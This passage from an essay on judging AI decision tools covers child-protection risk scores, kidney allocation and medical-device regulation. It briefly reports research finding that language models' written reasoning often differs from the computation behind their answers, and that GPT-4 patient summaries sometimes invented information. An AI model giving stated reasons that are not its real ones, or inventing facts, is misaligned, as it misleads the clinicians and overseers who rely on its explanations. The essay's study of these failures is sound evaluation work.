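An evaluation that uses removals as its standard has the same weakness. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared Allegheny's decisions before and after it introduced the score. Before the score, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about White children. The gap shrank by 3.3 points afterward. The researchers also found fewer needless investigations and fewer wrongly dismissed reports for both groups, but they judged each decision by whether the child was later removed. The study is therefore good evidence that decisions changed, but weaker evidence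 that children were safer. Vaithianathan also develops such tools.

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, used statewide hospital records to look for harm outside the child welfare agency's own files. Their trial covered 4,681 children in a Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted a child's removal from home.

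Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score, though chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. An index combining injuries with five other warning signs, such as exposure to drugs and avoidable emergency visits, was 0.05 standard deviations lower, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 5% of the time. The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the way of combining them. All six improved, though none of the improvements was statistically significant by itself. This is promising evidence of a benefit that a second trial should try to confirm.

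The agency's own records would have shown almost none of it. Grimon and Mills found no detectable change in removals or in new reports of maltreatment, but the trial was too small to rule out a sizeable effect on removals. New reports are a noisy measure because they depend on who is watching the child. Reports from police fell by 12.5% and reports from school staff rose by 7.6%, but either change could be due to chance.

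The teams investigated no more families than before, and no more of the children with high scores, so they were not simply following the score. The score summarized a family's history but left out the current allegation. Grimon and Mills therefore think it saved the teams from searching old files and let them concentrate on what the caller had just reported. If they are right, counting how often social workers agreed with the score would not have shown how it helped.

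A second randomized evaluation, with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, found a different pattern. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) report in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* that supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services. Fewer reports of maltreatment followed. The children may have been safer, but part of the drop may have occurred because children in foster care had less contact with the people who used to report their families. Hospital records would help here too, though they would not measure the distress of a child whom the agency removed unnecessarily.

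### Kidneys that nobody accepted

Organ allocation adds a dispute about values. In the United States, national rules set the order in which patients are offered a kidney from a dead donor. Each patient's transplant centre can refuse it, and the kidney deteriorates while the offers continue. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered in 2023 went unused. The organization handling a kidney can skip the order and offer it directly to someone likely to take it, but this passes over people with a better claim.

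An AI system could learn from past offers which kidneys to handle this way. But the records don't show whether centres made the right decisions. A centre may have refused a good kidney out of excessive caution, and since nobody transplanted it, nobody knows how well it would have worked.

Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, propose a framework that acts only when the uncertainty in its predictions cannot change the preferred action. It estimates *p*, the probability that a centre will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. Keeping the kidney in the sequence is a mistake if no centre accepts it in time, and the framework gives this mistake a cost of 1. Leaving the sequence is a mistake if a centre would have accepted the kidney anyway, and this has a cost of β. The average costs are then

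staying in the sequence: 1 − p

leaving the sequence: βp

Leaving is better when β*p* is less than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is below 1/(1 + β). The researchers set β at 0.5, which treats risking the loss of a kidney as twice as bad as passing over people needlessly. This makes the threshold two-thirds.

The framework uses a 99% confidence interval for *p* instead of a single estimate. For one group of kidneys the interval is 92% to 94%, so they stay in the sequence. For another it is 3% to 7%, so they leave. For a third it is 49% to 71%, which includes two-thirds, so the model abstains. Two models built from readable rules make these judgments, and the framework defers the case if both abstain or they contradict each other.

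The two models decided 93.5% of 21,574 past kidney cases and deferred 6.5%. The framework flagged 1,920 of the 2,738 better-quality kidneys that had ended up discarded (70.1%). It also flagged about 17% of the kidneys that had been accepted within 100 offers, or roughly 2,400, and each of those flags would have meant passing over people unnecessarily. The study does not show how people would handle deferred cases, because a more complex model stood in for the human reviewers. It also does not show that the 1,920 kidneys would have found a recipient outside the sequence or worked well afterwards.

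A narrow interval also shows only that past behaviour was consistent. If every centre refused a certain kind of kidney for the same bad reason, the model would predict with high confidence that they would refuse the next one. Pollack and colleagues therefore had an AI agent compare the models' 113 rules with medical research. It endorsed 62, referred 43 to doctors and proposed reversing eight. Six of the eight concerned donors with acute kidney injury, whose kidneys centres often refuse although studies suggest that many work well. The agent proposed keeping these kidneys in the sequence, but the research doesn't justify that, because a good kidney will still go to waste if centres keep refusing it. The research is a reason to persuade centres to accept these kidneys. Until they do, routing should rely on the prediction that they will refuse.

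### Evidence without an answer key

Researchers can change a detail that should not matter and see whether the advice changes. In a commentary reprinted by Stoyanovich and Wood, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus suggest sending two patient profiles, identical except for names typical of different ethnic groups, to health professionals who recommend treatments online. Researchers can give an AI system the same test. If the recommendations differ, at least one is wrong, and researchers don't need to know which. Consistent answers prove much less. The cost algorithm, for example, would have passed this test because it never saw a patient's race. People may also disagree about whether a detail is relevant, such as a patient's age when two people need the same kidney.

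Later events settle some disputed cases. Pathologists may disagree about a man's biopsy, for example, and his cancer may then spread within two years. These cases are valuable but seldom typical, because earlier decisions often determine which outcomes are seen, as with bail. If a kidney that some centres refused is transplanted and works for ten years, it shows that those centres were too cautious, but no one can observe how a discarded kidney would have worked. Researchers can sometimes get round this by studying donors who had one kidney transplanted and the other discarded. If the transplanted kidney worked, the discarded one probably would have too, unless it had damage of its own.

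Judges can also compare reasons instead of answers. Researchers would give them the AI's reasons and an expert's for the same case, unlabeled, and ask which reasons rest on true and relevant facts. An editor should first put both into the same format, because judges may otherwise reward fluent writing, much as readers of the Kenyan clinic notes may have rewarded fuller ones. Even then, the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer. *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the reasoning language models write out often differs from the computation behind their answers. Researchers can partly check this by changing a fact the AI called decisive. If the recommendation stays the same, the fact was probably not decisive.

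Letting the people affected choose which outcome a trial measures turns some disputes about values into testable questions. For example, men who have had prostate cancer could decide how to weigh sexual function against a lower risk of spread before a trial of treatment advice begins. The trial would then measure whether the advice gives men more of what they want, which may differ from what their oncologists would choose. This works less well when the people affected have opposing interests. A patient near the top of the kidney waiting list and one further down will not agree on how often kidneys should be offered out of order.

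Appeals provide evidence from real disputes, but reversal rates are easy to misread. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions, people appeal 50, and reviewers reverse 20, or 40% of the appeals. If the reviewers are always right, the agency was wrong in between 20 and 970 cases, because nobody reviewed the other 950. Sending a random sample of those to the same reviewers would narrow the range with little extra work. It would also cover people who cannot appeal. In the Colorado county, families whom the agency decided not to investigate often never learned that anyone had reported them, so a child left in danger by that decision was unlikely to contest it.

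Staff disagreement is even weaker evidence. AP reported that Allegheny County's social workers disagreed with the risk scores about a third of the time. They were therefore not following the scores blindly, but the disagreement rate does not show whether they or the scores were right.

### Agreement and conformity

Much of this evidence depends on people's opinions, so a sceptic can object that it measures conformity. In the mid-1980s, an AI system graded on its agreement with cardiologists might have scored well for recommending drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats but turned out to kill people.

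For questions of fact, the objection is correct. Agreement is a proxy for the truth, and researchers should replace it with outcomes as soon as they can. Until then, they can make agreement more informative. When a system disagrees with a panel, they could show the panel the system's argument and an equally well-written argument for the opposite answer. If the experts move towards the system's answer much more often than towards the opposite one, they are probably responding to something in the case. If they move towards both answers equally often, they are responding only to persuasive writing.

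On questions of value, the informed consent of people who must live under a rule is itself a reason to adopt it. Scientists cannot discover the correct value of β by following patients for longer. Keswani and colleagues asked 150 Americans which kind of AI they would prefer if all were equally accurate. For several of the 16 kinds of task, including medical allocation and bail, most preferred an AI that reasoned like a thoughtful person. The survey is small, and it shows what people would accept rather than what would be fair. A majority can also agree on a rule that mistreats a minority, so consent cannot be the only test.

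### Where a choice of values begins

Disputes about fairness can look like disputes about evidence. Two groups of 100 defendants, with invented figures, show why they may not be:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Marked high risk | 80, of whom 48 reoffend (60%) | 20, of whom 12 reoffend (60%) |
| Marked low risk | 20, of whom 2 reoffend (10%) | 80, of whom 8 reoffend (10%) |
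| Would not reoffend but marked high risk | 32 of 50 (64%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

The score means the same thing in both groups, yet harmless people in the first are more than six times as likely to be labeled high-risk. A real dispute of this kind arose over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica called it discriminatory because its error rates differed between groups. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant the same risk in every group. Researchers have since proved that a score generally cannot meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates, unless it makes no errors. Arrests partly reflect where the police look, so better data could show whether the rates really differ, but not which standard a court should prefer.

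A narrower racial gap needs the same care, because a county can narrow it by leaving more Black families alone or by intervening in more white ones. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that Allegheny's score alone would have led to investigations of 68% of Black children and 50% of white children, while workers who used it investigated 50% and 43%. This is compatible with the finding that the gap shrank after the county introduced the score, because that study compared workers with and without it. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) attributes the early reduction in the gap in open cases to more cases for white children. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether those children needed help and on how much intrusion is acceptable to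 find the ones who do.

Developers often make such choices without announcing them. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the Allegheny tool, examines how design choices can function as policy decisions. The tool normally shows staff only the highest score of any child in the home, so a family with children who score 5, 9 and 16 appears as a 16. When a score is above 17 and a child in the report is 16 or younger, staff see a high-risk notice instead of a number, and the default is to investigate. Researchers can estimate how many families each rule would affect and how many endangered children it would find, but they cannot calculate how many needless investigations are justified to find one child in time.

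A patient can often make this kind of choice for himself, and two men with the same tumour and forecast can sensibly make opposite decisions about hormone drugs. A kidney programme, however, has to choose one rule for everyone. A kidney with a 60% chance of early acceptance should leave the sequence when β is 0.5, where the threshold is two-thirds, and stay when β is 1, where the threshold is one-half. Pollack and colleagues leave it to future research to find out which β people would choose. Before anyone uses such a system, the programme could publish how many kidneys it would redirect and how many patients it would pass over at several values of β, so that patients, surgeons and the public can debate the choice of β.

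## How institutions decide that the evidence is enough

A kidney programme that chooses a value of β is deciding how bad one mistake is compared with another. Hospitals and regulators make the same kind of choice when they decide whether people may rely on an AI system, because they might approve a harmful system or reject one that would have helped. How much evidence they should demand depends on how much harm each mistake would do, whether they could reverse it, and how good care is without the system.

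### Two mistakes and the cost of delay

Suppose a tool has a 60% chance of preventing 5 harms per 1,000 patients and a 40% chance of causing 10. If a hospital adopts it at once, the expected result is

0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1

or one extra harm per 1,000 patients. The tool will probably help, but adopting it is still a mistake. If the hospital first runs a trial that settles the question, it will adopt the tool only if it works. The expected result is then 0.6 × 5, or 3 harms prevented per 1,000 patients from that point on.

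The trial itself would be expected to cause 10 extra harms if 10,000 patients got the tool during it. Real trials can also miss a benefit. If the trial had 80% power, the later gain would fall from 3 to 2.4, even if the trial never made a harmful tool look good.

Without a trial, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance that the tool works exceeds H / (B + H), where B is the number of harms it prevents if it works and H is the number it causes if it doesn't. Here the threshold is 10/15, or two-thirds. The threshold is lower where current care is poor. In a clinic where patients would otherwise see nobody with training, the same tool might prevent 30 harms per 1,000 if it works, which would lower the threshold to 25%.

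A hospital loses more by waiting for a trial when a tool is promising and will soon be obsolete. The first tool, with an 80% chance of working, would prevent an expected 2 harms per 1,000 if the hospital adopted it at once, and 4 if it adopted the tool after a decisive trial. If the software stays useful for ten years, waiting is worthwhile if the trial takes less than five years. If the software lasts three years, the trial has to finish within 18 months. Giving the tool to a random half of patients during the trial would extend the 18-month limit to two years, because some patients would benefit in the meantime.

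A hospital that can detect harm and stop has another option. Return to the 60% chance, and suppose the hospital treats 1,000 patients a year for ten years:

| Policy | Expected harms prevented over ten years |
|---|---|
| Adopt at once and never check | −10 |
| Run a two-year trial, then adopt if the tool works | 24 |
| Adopt at once, and stop after one year if it does harm | 26 |
| Adopt at once, and stop after four years if it does harm | 14 |

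Adopting the tool first is better than the trial only if the hospital would discover the harm within 18 months, which is difficult. If 5% of patients come to harm without the tool and 6% with it, a randomized comparison needs about 8,100 patients in each group. A hospital with 4,000 such patients a year would take about four years to treat enough for both groups, while twenty hospitals of that size would take about eleven weeks. Neither could quickly detect a harm that takes ten years to appear. Reversing adoption is also harder than switching off the software, because a hospital that no longer employs a second radiologist would need time to hire one.

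### What official standards require

Few institutions make this calculation explicitly. They mostly follow standards that set out what developers have to show. The main ones differ in their legal force and in the claims they cover:

| Standard | Latest known status | What developers have to show | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, AI-enabled devices | Draft guidance, October 2026 | Accuracy, or better decisions by users in a test | Incident reports; monitoring plans for some devices |
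| FDA, clinical decision support software | Final guidance, January 2026 | Nothing, if the software meets four criteria | No device duties if exempt |
| FDA, AI evidence in drug applications | Draft guidance, August 2026 | That a model is credible for one stated purpose | Checks that the model still suits that purpose |
| NICE, digital health technologies | Advisory framework, revised in 2022 | For diagnosis and treatment, better results than current care | Tracking of use and performance |
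| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law; these duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Suitable data, accuracy, robustness and human oversight | Monitoring and reports of serious incidents |

Most AI medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends different studies depending on the software's role. If the software works largely on its own, the maker can compare its outputs with the right answers. If it helps doctors interpret images, the maker usually runs a reader study, in which doctors read images with and without the software. A reader study measures how the software changes doctors' decisions, but usually in a test where those decisions don't affect any patient's care.

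In the draft, the FDA addresses several weaknesses of accuracy tests. It suggests that makers may need at least three geographically diverse American sites, and it asks for separate results by sex, age, race and ethnicity, and for an account of any difference between the version tested and the version released. It lists clinical outcome studies as possible evidence but doesn't generally ask for them. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but the FDA generally doesn't require a performance monitoring plan for a 510(k) device. This gap is serious because errors that follow AI advice seldom prompt a report. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, lists finalizing this draft among the agency's top priorities for the coming year.

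The rules on updates are more developed. A device maker can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the maker will test them. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker doesn't need a new application for each change it covers, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. This avoids keeping patients on an outdated version, but small losses in performance can add up over successive updates unless the tests also compare each update with the original standard of care.

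The FDA had authorized 1,357 AI-enabled devices by February 2026, according to a Reuters figure cited by IntuitionLabs. Few seem to have had trial evidence. In a 2025 *JAMA Health Forum* study, John Lin and colleagues examined the public summaries of 691 devices cleared by 2023. Six summaries reported a randomized trial and three reported patient outcomes. The true numbers may be higher, since almost half of the summaries did not state the study design and the study does not cover devices cleared since. But a hospital cannot assume that anyone has tested whether an authorized device helps patients.

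### Software that clinicians are supposed to check

Some decision support software needs no authorization because Congress decided in 2016 that it is not a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that, to qualify for this exemption, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also work from medical information and give recommendations to health professionals rather than patients. The fourth criterion, quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not "rely primarily" on it.

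The exemption is therefore for software that clinicians do not defer to. A program that suggests an antibiotic and shows the guideline and test results behind its suggestion could qualify, because a doctor can check them. A doctor who has 40 patients to see and accepts every suggestion without checking it is deferring to a system that no regulator has examined. The exemption would be easier to defend if hospitals measured how often clinicians check the suggestions, but studies of AI in primary care have rarely reported even how often clinicians overrode the AI.

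The FDA broadened the exemption in January 2026. The revised guidance lets more products reach the market without FDA review, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026). Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that the next day the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

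### Evidence for one stated purpose

Drug companies also use AI to produce evidence about their drugs. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on this has seven steps. A company states a question, defines the model's role in answering it (the "context of use"), assesses the risk, plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, reports the results, and decides whether the model is adequate for that role. In August, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) still called the guidance a draft.

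The risk of relying on a model depends on how much it influences the decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model predicts which trial participants can safely go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. If the model is the only basis for that choice, the company needs very strong evidence for it. If the evidence falls short, the company can collect more data or reduce the model's influence, for instance by also requiring a reassuring blood test. The same model can therefore be good enough for one role and not for another, so a single accuracy figure is not enough to judge it.

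Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, also asks for more evidence as technology gets closer to deciding care. Its evidence standards framework sets a lower bar for software that saves staff time than for software that diagnoses or treats. For software that diagnoses or treats, NICE looks for a good study comparing it with current care in a setting relevant to Britain, followed by evidence from real use. The study can measure improvement in diagnostic accuracy, so even this standard does not always require evidence of better health.

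NICE can also recommend a technology for use while researchers collect more evidence. In early assessments, it allowed four AI products that help clinicians find fractures on X-rays in urgent care, but advised against new use of chest X-ray software for patients referred by general practitioners, except in research. The difference is sensible because clinicians would still read every fracture image and the likely benefit was clear, while almost nobody had studied the chest software in patients referred by general practitioners. In the later British trial, prioritizing flagged X-rays did not speed up diagnosis, which gives some support to NICE's caution about the chest software.

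The EU AI Act applies well beyond medicine. Its high-risk uses include credit scoring, sorting job applications and AI in robot-assisted surgery, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) write in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that providers must manage risks, examine what their data really measure, give users adequate information, and design for accuracy, robustness and human oversight. None of these duties requires evidence that anyone ends up better off, though separate EU law requires clinical evidence for medical devices. The Act also bans a few uses outright. For example, employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's explanation cites the weak science behind such systems.

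A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Companies that follow the official standards can presume that they comply, but by October only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out. Providers still have no official standard for how accurate their systems must be.

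### The Validity Case

Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions grant permission for a specific claim instead of a product. An institution that wants to act on an AI output would write a Validity Case, which states the claim behind the decision and the evidence for that claim. It would have to explain why the data mean what the claim assumes, what else could account for the data, and why the evidence applies to the people and setting involved. It would also say what use the evidence justifies, who answers challenges, and what would make the institution stop. The format resembles engineers' safety cases, but it also covers what a score means and whether it is a fair basis for a decision.

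The main example is an employer whose model predicts which applicants will stay for a year. Managers read a low score as a lack of diligence, and the employer wants to reject low scorers automatically. This involves separate claims about accuracy, diligence and recruitment. The forecast may be accurate for people like past employees, but nobody has tested it on the kinds of applicants the employer used to turn away. The score doesn't measure diligence, because people also leave over bad working conditions or better offers. Even a perfect forecast would not show that rejecting low scorers improves recruitment.

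An assessor can reach four findings, each with its own consequence. The last three cases in this table apply the scheme to systems described earlier:

| Finding | Consequence | Case |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reformulate or withdraw it | A low retention score shows poor diligence |
| The claim makes sense but lacks evidence | Get evidence, narrow the use or hold back | AI Consult improves patients' health |
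| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow only that use, and monitor it | One radiologist reads mammograms that Transpara scores 1 to 9 |
| The evidence contradicts the claim | Suspend use and reconsider past decisions | Expected cost measures a patient's need for care |

A successful randomized trial also supports only a limited claim. A trial showing that AI summaries of patient records save doctors time does not show that the summaries are safe. A summary that changes "possible drug reaction" to "drug allergy" could keep a patient off the best antibiotic for years. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study of 100 emergency visits in which 42% of GPT-4's summaries contained invented information and 47% left out something clinically relevant, though the average potential harm was low. Newer models may do better, but a trial that measures only time saved would not show whether they do.

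The proposal also divides the work sensibly. The developer supplies evidence of what the system can do, and the hospital or employer shows that the system will work locally. An independent assessor steps in when the consequences are severe or the institution has a stake in the answer. Limits on use must appear in the software and in staff procedures, since few people will read them in a technical document.

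Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether Validity Cases lead to better decisions, and they warn that a completed template proves nothing. Under the scheme, graver consequences require stronger evidence, but there is no method for working out how much stronger. An assessor could use a Validity Case to establish exactly what the tool is supposed to prevent, then use the earlier calculation to decide whether a 60% chance of preventing it is enough.

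### Staged permission

An institution can allow a narrow use first and widen it as results arrive. A hospital might run X-ray software without showing radiologists the output until it has proved accurate on the hospital's own patients. Radiologists could then see the output after recording their own reading, and the hospital could run a randomized comparison to test whether this improves their final decisions. If it does, the hospital could let the software decide which images get a second reader. The software would clear normal images alone only after that arrangement had produced outcomes at least as good as before, and radiologists would still check a random sample.

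The FDA is considering a similar approach for generative AI. Its discussion paper of August 2026 ranks risk by how independently a system acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) contrasts software that gives a doctor a risk score for heart disease with software that tells a patient to seek emergency care. Systems would be tested on knowledge, communication and safety, partly following how doctors qualify. Developers would then confirm the results clinically, with methods ranging from tests on stored patient data or a silent run, where outputs don't affect care, to a prospective study.

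The comparison with doctors has limits. A medical examination works partly because a person who passes it usually also has ordinary abilities that it doesn't test, such as noticing that a patient has misunderstood. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, chatbots' examination scores poorly predicted how well people did when using them. A doctor's knowledge also changes slowly, whereas a supplier can replace a model between one patient and the next. The FDA paper raises the question of how device makers should detect changes in models that other companies supply.

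The paper also discusses whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty at authorization in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. As in the ten-year example, the answer depends on how quickly monitoring would reveal harm. The trade is reasonable for a system whose mistakes show within days and whose users pool their data, but not for advice about prostate cancer. Experience with accelerated drug approval suggests that permission should also lapse on a fixed date unless the promised results have arrived. The paper is for discussion only, and Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

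Early stages usually rely on a clinician to catch errors, which can be unfair to the clinician. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) warn in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* that companies may turn doctors into "liability sinks", who absorb the blame for faults that others built into a system. In their study, British doctors used mock AI tools in simulated consultations with actors playing patients. Both the doctors and the actors expected the doctor to be liable whatever happened. If permission depends on a doctor's check, the institution should therefore make sure she has the time and information to do it, and test how many of a few known errors she catches.

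### Demands that are too high or too low

Developers and some lawyers think regulators already ask for too much. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents device makers, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It says the calibration could be wrong "in either direction", however. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that postponing its requirements has delayed the problem without solving it.

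Their case is most persuasive where human care is poor or absent. Suppose X-ray software misses 20 of every 100 cases of pneumonia, a radiologist misses 10, and a nurse judging by symptoms alone misses 50. Replacing the radiologist with the software would add 10 missed cases, but giving it to the nurse could prevent 30. A rule that required the software to match radiologists everywhere would leave the nurse's patients with the least accurate diagnosis of the three. Regulators also tend to hear about patients harmed by a product they approved and seldom about patients who went without one, so public pressure pushes them towards caution.

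A strict standard can also be impossible to meet. It would be unreasonable to keep a tool as cheap as AI Consult out of clinics until someone pays for a trial of 139,000 people.

Low evidence standards do damage that is harder to undo. More than 100 organizations were still using Epic's first sepsis model four years after the Michigan study showed how poorly it worked. Once a tool is standard, doctors may think it unethical to withhold it from a comparison group, and staff may lose the habits needed to work without it. Low standards also discourage companies from producing better evidence. A company that can sell its software on an accuracy test gains little by paying for an outcome trial that might go badly, and hospitals have no easy way to tell whether its product is better than a rival's.

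RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to regulate models that academic medical centres build and use themselves, but under different rules from commercial devices. These centres can often measure results well, but the clinics with the most to gain from AI usually cannot. A tool that works in a teaching hospital may also fail where nobody can treat the conditions it finds.

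Those clinics could get help in a way that still shows whether it works. Suppose a health ministry wants the X-ray software in 40 clinics but can afford to equip only 20 this year. If it picks the first 20 by lottery, as many patients get the software as would have otherwise, and the other 20 clinics provide a fair comparison for a year.
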